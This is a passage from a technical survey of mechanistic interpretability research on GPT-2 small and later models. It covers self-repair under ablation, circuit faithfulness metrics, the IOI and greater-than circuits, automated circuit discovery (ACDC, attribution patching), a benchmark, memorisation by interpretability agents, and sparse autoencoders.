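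Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.2$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scaling makes up more than a third of the loss, even though no other component has responded to the ablation. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

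They traced another part to a few neurons in the later MLP layers that partly cancel the output of earlier heads. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron that depends on that head subtracts 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression works the same way, but with attention heads instead of neurons. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

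Dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although Wang and colleagues had guessed that it was why GPT-2 small learned to compensate. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues note were trained without dropout.

The label "backup" also looks doubtful. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when the name movers are intact. The backup heads also start copying names on IOI prompts if they receive the residual stream from before the name movers acted. It seems that both groups respond to the same cue, which the name movers usually act on first and remove. Rushing and Nanda took this as tentative support for the idea that each layer improves a running guess at the next token. They also gave evidence against that idea, such as the apparent lack of self-repair for previous-token and induction heads.

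Self-repair makes ablation a less reliable way to decide what belongs in a circuit, because an important head can seem dispensable. Rushing and Nanda did not think that this invalidates most circuits. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate rarely changes which ones stand out, though borderline heads are more likely to be wrongly left out.

### Ablation as a dose

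In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their view, later components always respond to the upstream signal in proportion to its strength, and ablation only changes that strength, so no separate repair mechanism switches on afterward.

To test this, they needed to vary the signal gradually. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, which for IOI means that the two names have changed places. Let $m$ be the midpoint between an upstream component's values on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ its value on the second prompt minus its value on the first. Setting the component to some value $v$ on the first prompt then amounts to a "dose" of

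$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the information about which prompt it is, and −1 gives the component its value from the other prompt. They claimed that the contribution of a later component $r$ to the answer follows a straight line between these points:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning that its contribution rises as the upstream signal weakens.

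Ahmad and colleagues developed this on true-or-false questions in four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then studied GPT-2 small, for which other researchers had already chosen the task and labelled the heads. They altered name movers 9.6 and 9.9 at several doses, using 300 pairs of prompts, and fitted a line for each of ten heads in the last two layers.

| Head | Role according to Ahmad and colleagues | Slope | Result |
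|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | follows the line |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 | follows the line |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 | follows the line |
| 11.6 | backup name mover | −0.058 | follows the line |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | follows the line |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 | follows the line |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 | follows the line |
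| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | curved response |
| 10.6 | backup name mover | −0.012 | no clear slope |
| 10.1 | backup name mover | −0.004 | no clear slope |

(Head 11.6 is not one of the 26 heads in the published circuit.)

All seven heads that follow the line are counterweights, but head 10.7 accounts for most of the total effect. Lowering the dose from 1 to 0 raises its contribution to the logit difference by 0.89, compared with 0.36 for the other six heads combined. McDougall and colleagues had already explained how head 10.7 responds to the name movers, so the new account adds least for the head with the largest effect. It does add something new about the backup heads, but their slopes are small or absent.

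The exception was 11.10, whose contribution first fell and then rose as the dose went down. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it depends on the name movers mostly through 10.7, which was free to change during the experiment. When they controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became almost a straight line, and its slope nearly quadrupled. This showed for the first time that 10.7 feeds into 11.10, the other negative head. McDougall and colleagues had already found that 11.10 compensates when 10.7 is ablated.

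The researchers also calculated the dose that ordinary mean ablation delivers. The median dose was close to 0 for both name movers, but doses varied a good deal between pairs. For head 9.6, 40% of pairs received a dose outside the range from −1 to 1, where the straight-line relation breaks down. Some of the erratic behaviour that Rushing and Nanda saw could therefore have arisen because they unknowingly gave each prompt a different dose.

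The evidence for the general law is limited. Ahmad and colleagues checked their lines at doses between those they had used to fit them, so the check shows a smooth response but does not rule out other smooth curves. When they refitted the lines without the unaltered dose, two of the later heads lost their clear slopes, and head 8.10, which the name movers cannot affect, gained one. They also found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited in the four larger models, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the two studies used different interventions and measures. For now, a fixed response describes head 10.7 well and plausibly describes several others.

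### How the test changes the faithfulness score

Miller and colleagues re-examined the 87% score. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested a model in the same way. The studies differed in what they replaced (whole outputs or single connections), what they put in its place (an average, or the output from another prompt), and whether they treated token positions separately.

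Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, at specific positions. Miller and colleagues kept the same circuit and changed these choices one at a time. When they replaced individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, which means that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This result is uncomfortable because the circuit is a claim about connections, and replacing individual connections tests that claim most directly. Scores fell when they used outputs from other prompts instead of averages, and also when they ignored token positions. Some results were below 0%, which means that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

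Even the order of the arithmetic makes a difference. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took a percentage. The alternative is to take a percentage for each prompt and average those. Two invented prompts show how far apart the answers can be:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
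| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average first, then take the percentage | 2.25 | 2.0 | 89% |
| Take percentages first, then average | | | 137.5% |

In this example neither prompt is close to 100%, yet the first method gives a respectable score. The circuit likewise matches the model on average across the real prompts, but not on many individual sentences. Scores varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent, and were consistently higher when the subject's name came first.

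Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested the same 26 heads in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* and found that the circuit's score depended heavily on what replaced the heads outside it. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's average logit difference, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit at all. On the same task and model, the circuit scored 0.956 when averages replaced the other heads' outputs and 0.644 when outputs from other prompts replaced them.

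Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct way to ablate, because the method partly defines the task. Replacing a component's output with its average over similar sentences keeps the information that a name should come next, while replacing it with zeros destroys that information, so the circuit would then need the components that supply it. They showed this on tiny transformers built from known programs, where the right answer is known. In one, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens. It belonged to the circuit if they replaced missing parts with zeros, but not if they used outputs from other inputs of the same length.

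The 87% score therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit, so two circuits' scores are comparable only if researchers measured them in the same way. The 26 heads may still be the right ones.

### Patching a single direction

Once it was clear that the S-inhibition heads send a position signal, a natural next step was to look for the direction in the heads' output that carries it. A researcher can patch only that direction, or a small group of directions (a subspace), instead of the whole output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argued that such an experiment can succeed for the wrong reason, by activating a pathway the model was not using.

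Take an invented component whose output has two coordinates. The first is 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, although later components would respond if it changed. This component therefore has no influence on how the model tells the two prompts apart. Now patch only the diagonal direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from the second prompt into the first:

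$$(1, 0) + \big[(-2, 0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$$

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to −1, so the model's output changes. Patching the component's whole output would give $(-1, 0)$, which later components treat exactly like $(1, 0)$. The direction $v$ therefore seems to carry the information that separates the prompts only because the patch changed the second coordinate.

Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of whole heads, so this objection does not apply to their main results. The risk is greater when researchers search automatically for the direction with the largest effect, because the search can return a mixture like $v$. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole component helps detect such mixtures. Researchers disagree about how far this counts as an illusion, and Ahmad and colleagues cite a reply that contests the claim.

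### The sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong

A circuit that explains how the model chooses between two names should also reproduce its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this in September 2026. GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on IOI, so they generated 100,000 test prompts and found 884 on which the model preferred the subject's name. They ran the 26-head circuit on all 884 and on 10,000 prompts that the model answered correctly.

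When the heads outside the circuit were replaced with their average outputs, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8% of the errors. Random guessing would have matched about half of the errors. Using outputs from other prompts instead of averages raised agreement on the errors to 40.6% but lowered agreement on the correct answers to 91.2%.

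The researchers tested whether the circuit failed to reproduce the model's errors simply because most of them were near ties, which any small disturbance could reverse. They paired 805 of the errors with correct answers that the model had reached by an equally narrow margin. The circuit still matched 94.9% of those correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. Circuits from three automated search methods were also worse at reproducing errors, to varying degrees, even though those methods are designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes.

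Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the circuit was missing. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one attention head at one position in the sentence, for a small set that would bring the errors back without spoiling the correct answers. They chose 63 and tested them on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced |
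|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Original with a constant bias towards the subject's name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| With 63 random additions of a similar kind | 17.3% to 41.3% | not stated |
| With the 63 chosen additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

Comparisons with the bias and the random additions show that the improvement does not come simply from making the circuit worse at the task or making it larger. But the circuit has grown from 26 heads at particular positions to 89, and it still does not reproduce a quarter of the errors.

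The chosen additions brought back 137 errors, which the researchers traced by patching. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". Most of these errors pass through the S-inhibition heads. In the full model, these heads also receive information that the published circuit leaves out, and this information weakens the signal that keeps the name movers from attending to the subject. When the researchers patched the weakened signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

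Some of that information comes from the object in the sentence. The researchers replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would have read if the word had been "snack", and changed nothing else. This corrected the answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the same swap, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the choice between "bone" and "snack" can affect which name the model outputs, though the researchers do not know which property of the word matters. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the logit difference varied so much between sentences, and the objects may be part of the reason.

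A smaller group of errors begins much earlier. Five heads in the first layer, together with the MLP layers after them, change how the model represents the correct name at the point where it first appears. The positive name movers then attend to it less, and the negative ones more. Patching this change alone into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Wang and colleagues had set the name movers' keys aside as an unlikely explanation. Their judgment still holds for the model's correct answers, but the keys matter for some of its errors.

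This is the most serious correction to the original account because it concerns what the circuit was supposed to explain. The 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small solves the task when it succeeds, but they are little help in predicting when it will fail, which someone checking a model for safety would most want to know.

### New facts, lessons about method, and repairs

| Kind of result | Findings |
|---|---|
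| New facts about the model | Head 10.7 suppresses copied words in all kinds of text. Head 11.10 depends on the name movers largely through 10.7. The object's name and the first layer's treatment of the correct name can tip the choice. |
| New facts about method | Ablation can understate a head's importance, partly because of layer normalisation. Faithfulness scores depend on the test. An average can hide disagreement on single sentences. Patching one direction can activate an unused pathway. |
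| Repairs to earlier claims | The negative heads are not specific to names. The "backup" heads also copy names when nothing is broken. Dropout is not needed for self-repair. The 26 heads account for the model's successes and for few of its errors. |

Later experiments mostly refined the account of the same steps, but in a few places they added new ones. The longest chain in the original circuit had four attention heads. Combining it with the later findings gives a chain of six, for example 4.11, 5.5, 8.6, 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10. The two added heads work in a familiar way, each finding a word that the model is about to repeat and lowering its logit. The influence of the object's name is less familiar, and researchers understand it least.

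The gains in method are larger, and they depended on the weights staying fixed. Zhang and colleagues could show what the 2022 circuit misses because they could run the same 26 heads on nearly 11,000 new sentences. But the largest gap in the original study remains. Zhang and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, left every MLP layer running, and none of these studies explains what the eleven MLP layers after the first contribute to the choice of a name.

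## Circuits for other tasks and automated circuit search

The studies of indirect object identification (IOI) left the MLP layers unexplained, but those layers perform most of the computation in another GPT-2 small circuit. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation.

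### The greater-than circuit

The researchers filled this template with 120 nouns that can have a duration, such as "war" or "pilgrimage", and with start years from the twelfth to the eighteenth century. GPT-2's vocabulary has single tokens for some common years, so they used only years that the model splits into two tokens, such as "17" and "32". If $Y$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit continuation $y$, their main score was

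$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > Y} p_y - \sum_{y \le Y} p_y$$

The score ranges from −100% to 100%. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. Its probabilities rise sharply just after the start year and fall 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because few wars in the training text last longer than that.

Hanna and his co-authors used path patching to find the components responsible, with a second set of prompts in which the start year ends in 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 will instead raise the probability of years after 01 if it receives its input from the second set, so the model gives more probability to years that are too early. The last four MLP layers (8 to 11, counting from zero) and attention head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the output.

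An MLP layer has no direct access to earlier tokens, so attention heads have to move information about the start year to the end of the sentence. More patching identified heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend to the "32" and write a signal for it into the residual stream at that final position. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, also belong to the IOI circuit, where they act as induction heads. MLP layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years above 32, and layer 11 raises the logits of roughly the first 50 of those years. Layer 8 acts mostly through later MLP layers. Patching its direct path to the output reduced the score by 14%, while patching its paths through those later layers reduced it by 39%.

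The researchers also examined the neurons in MLP layer 10. Most made almost no difference to the task, and none of the important ones computed greater-than alone. A single neuron can't, because its output always has the same pattern and varies only in strength, while the correct pattern depends on the start year. One neuron might favour the 40s and another the 60s. Added together, the contributions of the ten most important neurons roughly computed greater-than.

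When only the circuit's connections received the real start year and everything else received 01, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. With these inputs swapped, the score fell to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient for the task, and the model cannot do the task without it.

The circuit also works on some prompts that the researchers had not used to find it. On its own, it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on prompts about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on prompts about the price range of luxury goods. It recovered only 67.8% on a list of rising years, but adding one MLP layer and two attention heads raised this to 90.3%. If the prompt gives the year in which a war ended and the model must say when it started, GPT-2 small wrongly uses the same components and predicts a later year. When asked to complete "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY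 stands for any two digits, the model repeats YY and relies on other components.

These errors make it unlikely that the model has a general concept of numerical order. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and generalisation, since the MLP layers might store which years come after each start year. They found that the model's internal vectors for the years lie in numerical order along a curve, which could let the model compare them, but removing the dimensions that contain the curve hardly affected performance. Later researchers studied these MLP layers again using transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders.

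Work on the greater-than circuit extended circuit analysis to MLP layers and single neurons, but it did not uncover a much deeper computation. The circuit's longest chain has one attention head and four MLP layers, all used for a single comparison.

### The same heads in a different task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, tested whether each task has its own circuit. If so, explaining a model would require as many circuits as there are tasks. The researchers used a task called Colored Objects, in which the prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, for instance a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does badly at this, so they used GPT-2 medium, in which they had already found a version of the IOI circuit.

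Colored Objects and IOI look different, but both require the model to find a repeated word and use it to choose what to copy. In GPT-2 medium, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. "Content gatherer" heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy a colour. Blocking the content gatherers from attending to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had no effect.

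The researchers took the 2% of heads that mattered most for each task and found that 25 of 32 (78%) were the same. The circuits differed mainly in what controls the mover heads. In IOI, inhibition heads direct them away from the wrong name, and in Colored Objects, content gatherers direct them towards the right object. The inhibition heads are also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours, so it doesn't help.

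The researchers therefore adjusted four heads in the middle layers so that the circuit behaved as it does in IOI, and accuracy on the second task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. Few results on these models show so directly that an explanation found on one task can improve behaviour on another. However, the researchers described the experiment as a proof of concept, and they had picked the second task because they expected it to need similar steps. They also acknowledged that nobody has an exact way to measure how much two circuits overlap.

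The work on GPT-2 medium also showed that a component can have a different role in a larger model. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name. GPT-2 medium has one negative head, 19.1, which attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit instead. It was the most important head for getting the answer right.

### ACDC

Researchers found these circuits through a great deal of manual patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the process into three steps: choosing a behaviour, with prompts and a score to measure it; choosing the units to study; and patching repeatedly to remove whatever does not matter. They automated the third step with an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

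ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and often the researchers split each head further into its query, key and value inputs. Every component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so there is an edge from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges on this count. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph and a threshold $\tau$.
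2. Begin at the output and move backwards through the nodes.
3. For each edge into the current node, replace the signal on that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as an IOI sentence with three different names.
4. Measure how far the predictions are now from those of the intact model. If removing the edge has increased this distance by less than $\tau$, drop the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
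5. Return the edges that remain.

Let $G$ be the intact model, $H$ the graph so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same graph without the edge. ACDC drops the edge if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between their predictions. Here is an invented run with $\tau = 0.05$:

| Edge | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Increase | Decision |
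|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | drop |
| B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | keep |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | drop |
| D | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | drop |

The threshold applies to each edge separately, so small increases in divergence can add up. After four tests the divergence is 0.09, although no dropped edge raised it by more than 0.04. The order also matters, because if ACDC had tested D first, it would have compared the result with a more complete graph.

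On the greater-than task, one ACDC run kept 68 edges, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. These edges included all five types of component in the circuit. On IOI, using 50 sentences from a single template, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the published 26. That run took eight minutes on one GPU, using a coarser graph without separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept many more edges sometimes took hours.

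Conmy and colleagues then treated the published circuits as the correct answer and tested ACDC over a range of thresholds. They scored the results by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if a method perfectly separates the circuit's edges from the rest and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The table also includes a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation.

| Task | ACDC as described | With the task's own score instead of KL divergence | With zeros instead of corrupted prompts |
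|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

With its standard settings, ACDC did better on all three tasks than two methods the researchers adapted from work on shrinking networks. But changing one setting could lower its performance to chance. The run that found the 68 correct edges used the task's own score. Across all thresholds, ACDC did slightly worse than chance with that score, so the run probably succeeded partly because its threshold was well chosen.

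ACDC also tends to miss components that lower the score. On IOI it found the negative name movers only at a very low threshold, when it kept 443 edges and also returned heads that are not in the published circuit. It has trouble with redundancy too. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, ACDC removes the first because the second can still produce it, then keeps the second because no alternative is left. Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to catch this kind of failure.

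The comparison with published circuits is imperfect, because the people who made those circuits may have included or missed edges by mistake. ACDC has also been useful on a task with no published circuit. Conmy and colleagues describe a project in which researchers applied it to prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", where the next word should be "he". It found an MLP layer acting at the word "is", where the researchers might not have thought to look. Because ACDC finds connections but doesn't explain them, the researchers still had to work out what the components did.

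### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of every patch at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. Let $L$ be the score on the task, and let $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ be the signal on an edge for the original and the corrupted prompt. The effect of patching the edge is approximately

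$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The first factor is how much the signal changes. The second is the gradient, which measures how quickly the score responds to a small change in the signal. Two forward runs supply the signals on both prompts, and a single backward pass, the calculation used in training, supplies the gradients for all edges. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of the estimate and keeps as many as desired. On GPT-2 small, three passes replace nearly 33,000. (Syed and colleagues write that ACDC's cost grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but the published algorithm tests each edge only once.)

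The estimate can be inaccurate because the formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the signal. Consider a hypothetical edge with $L = 2e - e^2$, a clean signal of 0 and a corrupted signal of 1. The gradient at 0 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2, but the real effect is 1. If the corrupted signal were 2, the estimate would be 4 and the real effect zero.

Errors like these were common. In the small Python model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice too large overall. Attribution patching still recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks and on average, since it only has to rank important edges above unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues got better results in the Python model by running attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, and recommended this combination.

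Attribution patching can't use KL divergence, the measure that worked best for ACDC on GPT-2 small. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so every gradient there is also zero. Researchers have to supply a task-specific score instead, such as the logit difference.

One remedy for the straight-line error, called integrated gradients, is to average the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted values. In the invented example, the gradients at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 average to 1, which gives the correct effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for curvature.

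### A common benchmark

Each of these methods came with its own evaluation, often on IOI in GPT-2 small. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to compare them on equal terms. It includes GPT-2 small and three models from 2024, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

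IOI was the only suitable task for GPT-2 small, because a circuit for a task that the model can't do would explain nothing. The model chose the right answer 92% of the time on IOI, but got only 6% of the colour questions, 3% of the science questions and none of the addition problems right.

The benchmark avoids judging a method by one circuit of an arbitrary size. It asks each method for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the model's edges and measures the faithfulness of each:

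$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. One of the two final scores is the average distance from that value over all circuit sizes, where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges:

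$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. These are some of the results, with dashes where the method was too expensive to run:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Gemma 2, IOI | Llama 3.1, IOI | Llama 3.1, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
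| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. The table has no result for ACDC, so the benchmark does not show how ACDC compares.

Four quite different methods score 0.02 or 0.03 on GPT-2 small, and the differences between them appear only on other models. Results on GPT-2 small alone are therefore very little help in choosing a method for another model. Exact patching, for example, was best on GPT-2 small and by far the worst of the four on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they could run it on only a few examples. They also point out that it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

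The methods carried over to models dozens of times larger. On the harder science questions, the best score was 0.18, well below the scores on IOI but far better than choosing edges at random. These scores measure how well a method locates the parts that matter, not whether anyone understands what those parts do.

Researchers soon improved on the benchmark's first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the same benchmark, combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

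### When the answers are already public

After a search finds a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its components do, and they have begun to automate this step too, using language models. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such a system on Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's 2025 model. They gave it 20 prompts and a list of the components in a circuit. For each component, the system proposed hypotheses, ran patching experiments and inspected attention patterns, then described what the component does, typically using about 14 tool calls.

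The researchers compared the system's descriptions with published ones for six circuits, including IOI, greater-than and Colored Objects. A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether they matched. The system did fairly well, as did a simpler version that received a fixed set of results and could not design its own experiments.

Then they asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run anything. It listed the classes of heads with their exact positions. The three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, four induction heads and two previous-token heads all matched the published circuit. Its list of duplicate-token heads had the three correct ones and two incorrect ones. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

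The recall would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms, and it still got some heads wrong. To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, and then it fell sharply. If Claude had only been reciting the answer, scrambling should have made little difference at any level, so it was evidently using the experiments to some extent. Its steady accuracy at lower levels could reflect memory or an ability to see the pattern despite the scrambled results.

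Published circuits are imperfect tests even if Claude doesn't remember them. Claude could guess some mechanisms from the task alone, because researchers have documented only a few kinds. The published descriptions can also be wrong. Earlier researchers labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time.

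Haklay and colleagues tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 on a standard measure of how well separated groups are, compared with −0.28 for random groups and an average of 0.03 for the groups the system produced. This score evaluates only the grouping, not whether the descriptions are right.

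A known circuit becomes less useful for testing AI systems as more people write about it. GPT-2 small is still as good for experiments as ever, but an AI system that finds its IOI circuit may have learned it from published work. A fairer test would use a behaviour whose circuit nobody has published, and old models still have plenty of those.

### Removing layer normalisation

Researchers can also change an old model to make it easier to analyse. Removing layer normalisation would help, because its rescaling makes each head's effect on the logits depend on all the others and causes some of the self-repair. Without the rescaling, each component's direct contribution to the logits would depend only on its own output, and researchers could add up the contributions exactly.

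*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes how a team removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models up to the largest, GPT-2 XL. They removed it on a schedule during fine-tuning and added a term to the training loss. They then tried standard interpretability tools on the altered models, including attribution patching and direct logit attribution.

The drawback is that fine-tuning changes the weights, and the years of results on GPT-2 small describe the original ones. For example, head 10.7 may no longer suppress copied words in the fine-tuned model, so researchers would have to check before assuming that it does.

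## Sparse autoencoders on Pythia, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2

Automated search made circuits quicker to find, but their parts were still whole attention heads and MLP layers, and a single head can do several things. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads send later heads both a position and a name. An edge between two heads shows that information passes between them, but not what the information is. MLP layers are even harder to interpret, because many neurons can contribute to the same computation, as they do in the greater-than circuit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) argues that heads and neurons are so hard to interpret that circuits made of them are unsuitable for many practical uses.

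Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give researchers a finer unit of analysis. An SAE is a small network that learns a set of directions such that a model's activations at any moment are approximately a sum of only a few of them. If the superposition hypothesis is right, feature directions should have this property, because most features are absent from most text. Later work on individual neurons has challenged the hypothesis, but researchers can train and test SAEs whether or not it holds.

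An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, so it can show what information they represent, such as which day of the week the text mentions. To learn how the model computes that information or uses it to choose the next token, researchers also have to intervene on the features or trace the connections between them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be a vector of $n$ activations from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after one layer at one token. The SAE has a dictionary of $m$ features, usually many more than $n$. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

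$$\mathbf{c} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

- $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying it by $\mathbf{x}$ gives the dot product of each row with the activations, which measures how well they match.
- $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ holds one number per feature, which raises or lowers that feature's result.
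- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
- $\mathbf{c}$ is the resulting list of $m$ feature activations, most of them zero.
- $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a matrix whose columns are the features' directions, each of length 1.
- $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector that the decoder adds every time.
- $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two constant vectors to minimise the loss

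$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. In the second, $\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$ is the sum of the feature activations, and $\alpha$ is a number the researcher chooses. A larger $\alpha$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The SAE learns its features without labels, and researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the text on which it is active.

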